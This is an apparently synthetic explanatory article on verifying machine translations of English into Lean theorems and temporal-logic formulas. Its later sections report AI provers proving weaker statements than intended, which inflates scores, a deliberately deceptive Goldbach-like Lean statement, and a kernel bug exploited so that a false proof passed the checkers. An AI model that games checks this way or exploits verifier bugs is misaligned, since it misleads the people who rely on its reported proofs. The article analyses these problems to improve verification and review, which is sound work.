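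Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, try to check a translation without a reference. A language model reads the English statement and generates *probes*, other statements that should or should not follow from it. Lean then tries to prove which probes follow from the candidate translation and which imply it. A mismatch with the predictions suggests that the translation has changed the meaning. On a benchmark where fixed rules introduced errors such as a dropped hypothesis or reordered quantifiers, the method caught 89.6% of the wrong statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A model judge caught 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate. For these artificial errors, a faithful statement is about 9 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, a far higher likelihood ratio than for the round trips above.

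However, the difficulty with theorems affects the theory behind the method. Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful translation as one that is provably equivalent to an acceptable formalization. One of their examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum, which means that some x has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. A translator that swaps the quantifiers produces "for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true, since x can equal y. They call this version unfaithful, but their definition counts it as faithful because both statements are theorems.

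A perfect prover would prove the same probes from both versions. The method can distinguish them only because Lean's search is limited in steps and to 30 seconds per query, so its verdict depends partly on what Lean fails to prove. Dropping a hypothesis, by contrast, often makes the statement false, and its false consequences can then reveal the error. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using the method to decide which statements experts should examine first, and warn against using it to replace the experts.

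### When the reference is wrong

Most accuracy figures for translators come from comparing their output with reference formulas, so errors in the references distort the figures. Liu and colleagues, who tested BEq on ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, say it is unsuitable for benchmarks with poor references. Wang, Huang and colleagues later excluded ProofNet and miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, from their source data because earlier studies had found many mismatches between the English and the Lean.

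*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), an audit of the miniF2F benchmark, found errors in about 40% of the formal statements, all of which had compiled. Most of the problems were also simpler in Lean than intended. If all of those errors changed the meaning, a translator that made no mistakes would match only about 60% of the references, while one that had learned the benchmark's errors could score higher. Many researchers had used miniF2F since 2021, and *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* notes that they were still finding new errors in April 2025.

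Systems trained on reference formulas can inherit errors in those formulas. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) describes a model that learns to score translations by training on equivalence checks against reference formulas. Once trained, it needs only the problem and the candidate translation. The researchers say they do not assume that a reference fully captures what a problem's author meant.

Generated benchmarks such as *VERIFY* start from the formula, so the reference is right by definition. But the English sentence may be wrong or ambiguous, as sentences with "until" are.

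## What a completed proof adds

A completed proof settles whether a statement is true, which most of the checks so far do not. When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions used in the statement. Nobody has to read the proof to rely on this, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) points out. Similarly, if a model checker passes a machine design M against a formula φ, then ⟦M⟧ ⊆ ⟦φ⟧, so φ allows every behaviour M can produce.

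The axioms matter because a file can add its own, and the kernel will accept a proof that assumes its conclusion as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and this list also shows whether a "sorry" was left in the proof. Lean's standard axioms are rarely the problem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result by B. Werner that translates a version of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinities.

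Definitions are a bigger problem because they determine what the statement means. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

### Which mistranslations a proof rules out

If the theorem an author has in mind is true, a false translation can't match it. A sound kernel never accepts a proof of a false statement, so a completed proof rules out every false translation, including those that passed all the earlier checks. For example, Lean compiled the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros, and one human reviewer gave full marks to the matrix exercise that was missing an assumption, but both statements are false and so can't be proved.

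If the intended theorem can be proved, so can a translation that is too weak, because it follows from the theorem. The weaker statement is often easier to prove. When Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, revised the miniF2F benchmark, it found theorems that had become trivial in Lean and others that had become impossible. Somebody may inspect an impossible statement because every prover fails on it, but a trivial one just raises the prover's score.

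Model checking has the same asymmetry. One possible controller switches the heater off whenever the door opens and keeps it off until the door is closed. It fails candidate B if the door may stay open, but it passes A, C and D.

How much a proof says about the translation also depends on how hard the intended theorem is. Take some invented figures: 90% of translations are faithful, and the prover succeeds on 30% of the unfaithful ones because they are true and easy. If it also proves 95% of the faithful statements, as it might for textbook theorems, the probability that a proved statement is faithful is

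0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 97%.

For famous open problems, the prover might succeed on only 2% of the faithful statements. The same calculation then gives a 37.5% chance that a proved translation is faithful, so finding a proof makes it less likely that the translation is faithful. Something similar happened with the Erdős problems, where most of the technically correct answers addressed an easier question than the intended one.

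A prover can also try to prove a statement's negation. DeepSeek-Prover's developers filtered statements by attempting disproofs in parallel, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). If the statement is meant to express an established theorem, a disproof shows that the translation or its source contains a mistake. If it is meant to express an open conjecture, a disproof may instead show that the conjecture is false.

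### A proof as a test of definitions

Some formal statements depend on so many definitions that few people could check them all. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, known as the sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof.

In the post for Xena, Buzzard reports that the file with Axiom's statement imports over 250,000 lines of Lean from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Buzzard calls Axiom's proof "by far the strongest evidence" that the statement is right.

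The reasoning works because the theorem requires the list to be complete. If a mistake in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, produced some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and nobody could prove it.

The proof offers no such protection against a list that includes too much. If a mistake made one entry so loose that every group satisfied it, the statement would be true and very easy to prove. A separate proof could rule this out for the sporadic entries by showing that any group matching one of them is simple and has the known number of elements, because no other simple group has the same number of elements as a sporadic one.

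A statement without a proof lacks even this support. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Until someone proves the conjecture, the best way to test the definitions in that code is to prove simpler facts about them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes how Mathlib gained a definition of the Riemann zeta function. The project also proved that the function equals π²/6 at 2 and satisfies Euler's product formula and the functional equation. A mistaken definition would be very unlikely to pass all three tests. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis uses this definition, so it has good support even without a proof of the hypothesis.

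### Lean code that proves something else

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, but also estimates that around 45% of the papers have it, which would be about 325, so the total is uncertain. For around 38 of the 290 (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these 38 papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

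OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that the company released some formalizations before they were complete. The count doesn't show that the other 252 or so statements match their papers. Buzzard sees no reason to expect problems, but notes that nobody had yet done the necessary tests for many of the papers.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a smaller audit, found the same kind of gap between one website's claims of machine-checked results and the 26 Lean files behind them. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove.

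### Aristotle on 823 problems

A system that writes both the statement and the proof can prove something easier than the original problem. Aristotle takes a problem in English or rough Lean and returns Lean code with a finished proof, correcting errors in the statement as it goes. Igor Rivin tested it on problems from a 1925 collection by Pólya and Szegő. In *From 2.8% to 100%* (igorrivin, January 2026), Rivin reported success on all of the first 80, counting every finished proof as a success.

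By March, Rivin had extended the test to 823 problems and looked at what Aristotle had proved. In igorrivin's *From 67% to 97%* (2026), 97.6% of the problems have a complete proof that Lean accepts, but only 67.3% have a faithful statement. One problem is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number of units on a two-pan scale in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that there is a way but left out the claim that there is only one. For another problem, it proved some helper lemmas but never stated the main theorem.

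These percentages limit how much evidence a finished proof can give that a statement is faithful. Even if Aristotle proved every faithful statement, it would still have proved an unfaithful one for 30.3% of the problems, or 93% of all the unfaithful statements. The likelihood ratio of a proof is therefore at most 1/0.93, or about 1.08, so in this test a proof was almost no evidence that the statement was faithful.

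The 67.3% is uncertain because Rivin does not say who judged whether the statements were faithful. Three days earlier, igorrivin's *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (2026) described a smaller run on the same book that used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, as the judge. If Rivin used the same method for the 823 problems, the figure comes from a single model's ratings. Rivin was also presenting a competing system, which scored 97.4%.

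Human reviewers rated Aristotle more highly in Zhang and colleagues' study, approving 47 of the 53 translations that compiled (89%), though they missed some errors that were found later. The problems and judges differed, so neither figure is a general error rate for Aristotle.

In the smaller run, seven general-purpose models wrote statements without proving them, and the judge recorded 118 missing hypotheses and 74 extra ones. Dropping a hypothesis often makes a theorem false, so an attempted proof would expose many of those mistakes, but adding one can only make a theorem easier to prove. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the translators, made a mistake that an attempted proof could expose. It started its sums one term too early, so its statement implied that every convergent sequence contains the number 0.

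In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, one agent writes each statement about a program before the prover starts, and the software stops the prover from editing it. A tool called Comparator then checks that the final file contains no "sorry" and uses only approved axioms. The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. These precautions prevent the prover from choosing an easier statement, but they can't correct one that was already wrong.

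### An easy theorem that looks like Goldbach's conjecture

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately constructed such a statement. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis starts from a version for even numbers n ≥ 6, which requires odd primes p and q with p + q = n. The Lean statement replaces this equation with a condition that amounts to

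(p + q) ∸ n = 0.

Here a ∸ b means max(a − b, 0), which is how Lean subtracts natural numbers, since they can't be negative. The condition therefore only requires p + q to be *at most* n, though it looks like a rearrangement of p + q = n because Lean writes ∸ as an ordinary minus sign. Setting p = q = 3 satisfies it for every n in the range. For n = 20, for example, Lean computes 6 ∸ 20 = 0.

All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true. Karazoupis then used exact arithmetic to test the pair (3, 3) on 999,998 even numbers, and its sum matched only one of them, 6. Also requiring n ∸ (p + q) = 0 would restore the conjecture, because both differences are zero only if p + q equals n.

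Karazoupis set out to mislead, so the demonstration shows that such a mistake can survive, but not how often one occurs. Lean's conventions can also lead to accidental mistakes. In the definitions Rivin's seven models wrote for the fraction of a sequence that falls in an interval, the most common failure was using whole-number division, which gives 0 unless every term is in the interval. Lean's derivative function likewise returns 0 where a function has no derivative. Course notes by math-xmum give the example of a step function, where Lean accepts that the derivative at the jump is 0.

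Anyone who knows how subtraction works in Lean can find Karazoupis's trick by reading one line. The greater worry is an AI-generated development of millions of lines, where the same trick could sit in a definition far from the final theorem. But Karazoupis notes that if people have independently confirmed the final statement and its definitions, correct code around an invalid step can't make the step valid. If the kernel is sound, a reader who wants only the theorem doesn't have to check the rest of the proof for mistakes.

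### Navier–Stokes, layer by layer

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 attracted two main criticisms, and neither is about whether the Lean theorem is true. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow can "blow up", or become infinitely fast at some point.

Most experts care about whether a blow-up can happen without an external force. OpenAI's proof uses a force constructed to cause one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians then proved that the method cannot extend to the unforced case. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the most important problem remains unsolved. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach behind the proof, defends including a force because all known fluids are subject to one.

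Option C of the official prize statement permits an external force like OpenAI's. Charles Fefferman wrote the statement in 2000 for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution. OpenAI solved the problem as the institute had stated it, and Silvestre agrees that the prize problem is settled. The complaint that OpenAI solved the wrong problem is therefore about the difference between the official statement and the experts' question. That difference existed before anyone translated anything into Lean.

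The Lean theorem is about blow-up with a force, and its proof is valid. Bastounis and colleagues criticize how people have interpreted the Lean code, but they agree that it shows the theorem is correct.

**The written proof** is the subject of their criticism. OpenAI described its Lean files as formalizations of the results in its papers, but some of the lemmas differ. One concerns an equation Nu = F, where N takes the derivative in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined). Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches in size. The two versions of the lemma bound the solution u as follows, with constants C and K that depend on m:

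- written proof: ‖u‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖u‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

To control m derivatives of the solution, the written version requires control over m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean version requires m + 5. Both arguments break F into waves of different frequencies k. If s derivatives of F are controlled, the waves shrink roughly like |k|⁻ˢ. Solving the equation can lose one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives of the solution loses another m. The waves in the result therefore still shrink like |k|⁻³ when s = m + 4, and like |k|⁻⁴ when s = m + 5. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies converges if the waves shrink like any power faster than |k|⁻², so either choice works. The Lean lemma is weaker because it requires one more derivative of F, but it is strong enough for the Lean proof.

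A second lemma, which bounds an effect of the fluid's pressure, differs more between the two versions. The Lean bound involves a quantity that is absent from the written bound, and the written bound doesn't follow from the Lean one. The proofs also differ substantially.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not check the written proof, though they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. In a simple example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model found the right factors and returned a valid proof, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

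The mismatch in the lemmas doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether forced blow-up is possible. It does matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound, because the Lean lemma does not establish it. Checking the written argument is a separate task, and it is the one that Bastounis and colleagues' ambiguity theorem applies to. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that includes such a check. The system requires that Lean accept the proof, that each intermediate lemma in the written proof have a matching Lean lemma, and that the main Lean proof use these lemmas where the written proof does.

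### When the kernel accepts a false proof

The argument that a proof rules out false translations depends on the kernel being sound, and in the summer of 2026 Lean's was not. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that if one starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it when it is even or replaces N with 3N + 1 when it is odd, one always reaches 1. Lean accepted Kumar's proof, but the proof relied on a kernel bug and has no bearing on whether the conjecture is true.

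In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes a kernel bug that made it possible to prove "False", from which any statement follows. Lean users can define a type in terms of itself, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To process some of these definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If no field in the original definition used a particular parameter, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. An attacker could exploit this by supplying an expression of the wrong type. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression, so the attacker had to send the definition directly to the kernel.

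On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "False" and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released the repaired version the same day.

Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but the version used had an unrelated bug, which an expression in the file exploited. The bug had been fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the file.

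The episode started an argument over the value of independent checkers. On July 30, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some evidence for their value. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, but Lean's release notes describe a later bug that let a false proof past both the kernel and nanoda.

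A more thorough remedy is to verify the checker itself. Lean added four more kernels in October, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's supervision, and proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking algorithm can't accept a proof of "False". The official kernel checked Claude's proof. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make the running program misbehave, so the developers added a Rust version, con-ron, with a proof that it follows con-leche's algorithm.

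Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. Reviewers could also spot the cheat in Kumar's file. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager in which one participant predicts that a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny within a year.

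## What human review adds after the checks

Two engineers typed the same heater sentence, but one meant A and the other meant B. A reviewer can tell which meaning each engineer intended by asking whether a door that stays open forever would break the requirement. None of the automatic checks had the engineers' answers to this question.

Let t be a behaviour, and suppose that the author truthfully says whether t is acceptable. A program can work out whether the formula φ allows t, so there are three cases:

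- The author accepts t but φ forbids it. Then φ is too strong.
- The author rejects t but φ allows it. Then φ is too weak.
- The author accepts t and φ allows it, or the author rejects t and φ forbids it. Then φ is right about t but may be wrong about other behaviours.

A single answer can show that a formula is wrong, but no finite number of answers can prove that one is faithful, because there are infinitely many behaviours. The exception is when the faithful formula is on a finite list of candidates, since the answers can then rule out all the others.

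Only someone who knows what the requirement was meant to say can give these answers. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) asked three domain experts to list as many reasonable readings as they could of requirements for a ventilator, an autopilot and robots working with people. One ventilator requirement had 64 readings. Picking the intended formula out of 64 different ones takes at least six yes-or-no answers, and a logician who had only the text would have to guess them all.

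Running the checks first saves reviewers some work. In NeuroNL2LTL's error breakdown, the parser and Spot remove about 205 of every 1,000 outputs. But the 517 wrong formulas that remain are all well-formed and non-trivial. Most of them apply an operator to the wrong part of the formula or use one temporal operator in place of another, so the reviewer has to find mistakes that look like something a person might have meant.

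### Reading the formula

Greenman and colleagues began studying misunderstandings of LTL after two of them attended a research talk where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to the logic. They later had people translate short formulas into English, which is close to what a reviewer does. Students got 23% wrong in one round and 24% in another, and researchers got 15% wrong. Half the students in the first of these rounds, and 9 of the 11 in the other, misread U as if the awaited event might never come, a mistake that would leave a reviewer unable to tell A from B.

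In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues compared three tasks across five surveys. The table shows the shares of wrong answers. The first three groups answered questions about a version of LTL for finite behaviours.

| Group | Judging whether a behaviour satisfies a formula | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
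|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course about autonomous agents, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| The same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of a research symposium on the logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same course, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows are not closely comparable. In every row, though, people made the fewest mistakes when judging a single behaviour and the most when writing a formula.

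Clerical errors are also hard to spot in long formulas. *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, by Meng, Lorch and colleagues, describes a translator built at GE Aerospace and tested on an aircraft's landing gear. One requirement applies if a door stays closed for more than seven seconds after a valve opens. The model was supposed to write a term for each second from one to eight, stating that a door is closed at that second. It wrote the terms for seconds one to six, then the term for second eight twice. The formula therefore ignores whether any door is closed at second seven. Because its lines are nearly identical, a tired reader could easily miss the gap.

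### Reading an explanation

Engineers who don't know temporal logic can't check a formula by reading its symbols, but a language model can readily explain it in English. The model may, however, describe what the formula was supposed to mean rather than what it actually says. Given the formula with the missing second, it might well write "if a door stays closed for more than seven seconds", which matches the requirement and hides the error.

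Meng and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that a model's explanation preserves the formula's meaning. Their tool therefore adds a second explanation, which fixed rules produce directly from the formula, with parentheses to show what each operator covers. In the same style, the two formulas that differ by one parenthesis would read:

- A: always (if (the door opens), then ((the heater is off) weakly until (the door is closed)))
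- C: if (always (the door opens)), then ((the heater is off) weakly until (the door is closed))

Someone who has never seen an LTL formula can now spot the misplaced "always". The explanation is ugly, but it is guaranteed to include every condition and preserve any mistake in the formula.

It can still mislead, because the rules turn operators into English words and readers bring their own meanings to those words. Another landing-gear requirement states that in normal mode the valves that move the gear may operate only when all three doors are locked open. Let v mean that a valve is on, n that the system is in normal mode, and d that all the doors are open. For each valve, Meng and colleagues wrote a formula of this form by hand:

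G(¬v U (n ∧ d)).

The model produced the same formula, and they scored it as perfect. But U requires the awaited event to happen, and G applies this at every step, so the doors must keep opening for as long as the system runs. The formula also forbids operating the valves outside normal mode, which the requirement does not cover. A more direct translation would be G((n ∧ v) → d). A reviewer could approve the paraphrase "Always, the valve is off until the system is in normal mode and the doors are open" because it sounds harmless. An explanation for reviewers should add "and the doors must open at some later point".

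Meng and colleagues tested the translator but not reviewers. Using a small model with about seven billion parameters, they translated 19 requirements and judged nine translations perfect, eight partly right and two wrong. Someone who knew temporal logic had reworded the requirements beforehand, so the results do not show whether an engineer without that knowledge would have caught the errors from the explanations.

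### Matching pieces to phrases

nl2spec, the translator by Cosler and colleagues, shows the user the whole formula together with a list of phrases from the requirement, each next to its own small formula. The user can add, delete or correct an entry, after which the model writes the whole formula again. For instance, "a holds until b holds or always a holds" can be grouped in two ways, and a user can choose between them by entering a piece with explicit parentheses. The list also makes wrong atoms easy to spot, such as "the door is closed" next to o.

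However, a translation can be wrong even when each of its pieces is right. A and C both translate "the door opens" as o and "the heater must stay off until the door is closed" as ¬h W c. They differ only in what G covers, so a list of pieces may look the same for both.

A model can have good translations of a sentence's parts and still combine them wrongly. In the nl2spec study, Cosler and colleagues took 11 sentences that the model Codex had translated correctly and another model, Bloom, had not. When they gave Bloom the pieces Codex had generated for those sentences, it got 4 right but still combined the pieces wrongly in the other 7.

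SynthTL, which Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) describe in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models and Model Checkers*, removes that step by arranging the pieces in a tree and having a program, rather than a model, assemble them. At the top of the tree, the heater sentence might be "When P, Q", with P for the door opening and Q for the heater rule. The reviewer sees G(P → Q) if the translation will become A, and (G P) → Q if it will become C, so the scope error appears in a formula with only two letters. Further down the tree, the reviewer checks P and Q separately, and never has to read the complete formula.

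Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel applied this method to a description of a bus protocol, the rules that parts of a chip follow to exchange data. For the controller, the model's alternatives could be combined into more than 7 × 10¹⁶ formulas. The reviewer checked 96 pieces and corrected 18 of the small formulas and 11 of the ways the model had split up a phrase. On average, a corrected formula was 3% of the size of the final formula.

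SynthTL can also take several translations of the same phrase and use a model checker to search for a combination that the hardware design satisfies. This works well if the design is right, but if the design is faulty and the sentence is ambiguous, the search may pick the reading that hides the fault. Suppose a reviewer accepts both A and B as reasonable, and the design has no motor to close the door. The search will reject B and keep A, so if the engineer meant B, the missing motor will go unnoticed.

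Some requirements are also hard to divide this way, because a phrase's meaning can depend on the rest of the sentence in a way that no single sub-formula captures. In their later study, Mendoza and colleagues found 101 such requirements among 218, and SynthTL translated none of those 101 correctly.

### Accepting and rejecting behaviours

A reviewer can also judge example behaviours without seeing any formula. In the two most useful examples for the heater, the door opens at the first step and never closes.

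| What the heater does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays off throughout | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Is off at the first step and comes on at the next | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

The tool should show the engineer the second row first, because two candidates allow it and two forbid it. Rejecting it rules out C and D, and the engineer's answer about the first row then decides between A and B. Accepting it rules out A and B, and the engineer's answer about a third behaviour, with the heater already on when the door opens, decides between C and D. This order needs only two answers, while starting with the first row could take three.

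ARTEMIS, the system in Mendoza and colleagues' 2026 study, applies this idea to long lists of candidates. At each turn it looks for a behaviour that about half the remaining candidates allow. Halving the list this way usually takes about log₂ n questions for n candidates. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, can need n − 1 because each question separates only the two most likely candidates. The maximum for any one requirement was 11 questions with ARTEMIS and 93 with LTLTalk. On average, LTLTalk needed 1.7 times as many questions as ARTEMIS overall, and 2.5 times as many when there were more than ten candidates.

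ARTEMIS also keeps its questions small by asking about one phrase at a time, with about three variables per question on average. A language model first splits the requirement into phrases and translates each into a restricted English with fixed meanings, where "upon" refers to the moment a condition first becomes true and "whenever" to every moment at which it is true. Before the questions begin, the reviewer confirms that the phrases leave nothing out, such as the condition that a pilot is not in control. One autopilot requirement includes the phrase "shall latch an autopilot pullup", which doesn't specify when the manoeuvre starts or how long it lasts. ARTEMIS had nine candidate meanings for it and needed three answers to choose one.

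No person answered these questions in the evaluation. A program simulated the reviewer by consulting an expert's formula, so it never made a mistake. Real reviewers do, and a search that halves the list has no redundancy, since one wrong answer discards the right formula for good. If a person answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of 11 correct answers in a row is

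0.95¹¹ ≈ 57%.

Asking a few extra questions at the end, including some whose answers should follow from earlier ones, would catch many of these slips. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents another method that learns formulas from a teacher's judgements of behaviours. It leaves a study with human users and unreliable answers to future work.

For the evaluation, Mendoza and colleagues also guaranteed that the right formula was on the list by adding the experts' formulas to the candidates. They did this because the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had failed to produce a plausible formula in 1,000 attempts for 31 of the 218 requirements.

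When the right formula is missing, even truthful answers can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the engineer intends the pattern catalogue's other reading, on which the rule applies only if the door closes later. This engineer accepts the second row of the table because the door never closes, and accepts a heater that is on as the door opens for the same reason. These answers eliminate every formula except C, so the tool returns C, which is the worst translation of the four.

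One more example would reveal the problem. Suppose the door opens, the heater stays on, and the door closes three steps later. C allows this behaviour, but the engineer rejects it. A tool should therefore also test the surviving formula with examples of what it allows and forbids. STL Debugger supports this for signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL with time limits and numerical measurements. The user writes a formula, looks at example behaviours, and revises the formula where it doesn't match the intent. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which presents formulas for dangerous driving situations, reports that its authors found the tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

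### A tendency to approve

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell that a specification is too weak. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag, each with an STL specification for the blue team's robots. The intent was for blue to win. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some such plan would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

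They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. They also approved too readily, answering mostly correctly when the specification guaranteed a win but mostly incorrectly when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer who imagines the heater behaving well and checks that the formula allows it makes the same mistake, since A, B, C and D all pass that test.

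Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher. They were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence would not have helped identify which approvals to trust.

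The participants were new to the game and had little at stake, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to engineers checking real robots. Engineers know their own machines better than the participants knew the game. But real intents are often vaguer than the short, explicit rule used in the experiment, and many real specifications are longer.

A follow-up experiment at the same MIT laboratory tried to make reviewers examine the specification more closely. Some of the 55 participants had to draw robot paths that satisfied the specification before they gave a verdict. They took about twice as long as those who only read it. They were right 66% or 67% of the time, depending on whether software checked their paths, compared with 62% for the readers, but the difference was not statistically significant. These scores can't be compared with the earlier 45% because this experiment had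 only two possible answers. When the software did not check the paths, a third of the paths broke the specification. Reviewers may therefore need a tool that finds the awkward behaviours for them.

A "verified" label could strengthen the tendency to approve. Participants in the first experiment did not know how often the specifications were valid, and Siu and colleagues leave open how expectations about validity would affect the bias. A label creates an expectation that may be far too high, since most of the NeuroNL2LTL formulas that passed every check still did not match the reference. A reviewer who sees "verified" next to a formula may assume that most of the work is done. Showing reviewers the same formulas with and without the label would measure this effect. Until then, a tool can state what it checked, for example "can be satisfied and can be violated; not yet compared with the requirement".

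### What an imperfect reviewer leaves behind

Suppose 1,000 translations include 278 right ones and 517 wrong ones that pass the automatic checks and reach a reviewer. The reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. These two rates are hypothetical, as are the variations in the table.

| Formulas remaining | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 278 | 517 | 35% |
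| After one reviewer who catches 80% of errors | 250 | 103 | 71% |
| After a second, equally good reviewer whose mistakes are independent | 225 | 21 | 92% |
| After a second reviewer who catches only half of what the first missed | 225 | 52 | 81% |
| After one reviewer who catches only 40% of errors | 250 | 310 | 45% |

The first reviewer's approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 (0.9/0.2), compared with about 1.4 for the automatic checks, but almost three in ten of the approved formulas are still wrong. The second reviewer's value depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. Two engineers from the same team who both read U as W will approve the same formulas, while a colleague who is affected by the machine's behaviour may notice something they miss.

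The last row is closer to the capture-the-flag result, in which people missed more than half of the specifications that allowed a loss. With a reviewer like that, more of the formulas that remain after review are wrong than right.

If the reviewer had received all 1,000 translations unchecked and had rejected every malformed or trivial one, the same 250 right and 103 wrong formulas would have remained. The automatic checks would then have saved a fifth of the reading without making the result more accurate. They would also have lowered the reviewer's measured catch rate from 86% (619 of 722 errors) to 80% (414 of 517). A catch rate measured on raw output therefore overstates how well the reviewer catches the plausible errors that remain after the checks.

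With a much better translator, false alarms become the main problem. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 formulas are right and the reviewer has the same error rates as before. The reviewer approves 891 right formulas and 2 wrong ones, so 99.8% of the approved formulas are right. But of the 107 formulas the reviewer rejects, only 8 are wrong. Discarding or "repairing" every rejected formula would therefore do more harm than good, so rejected formulas should get a second look. A reviewer who sees only one wrong formula in a hundred will probably also find it harder to stay alert.

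A team can estimate how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing deliberately altered formulas into the review. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, the true catch rate for such errors probably lies between about 67% and 89%. The alterations should resemble the translator's real mistakes, such as a moved parenthesis or U in place of W, because a reviewer will catch crude ones too easily. Planting such errors also gives reviewers a reason to keep looking.

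### An order of work

No study cited here compares complete review procedures, but the evidence supports some choices about who should review. Review needs two kinds of knowledge, which one person may not have. Whoever owns the requirement should judge the behaviours, and someone fluent in the logic should check the formula, the glossary and any background facts the solver used. The person who ran the translator can do either job but should not be the only reviewer, because they have already seen the formula and may have accepted it as what the sentence means.

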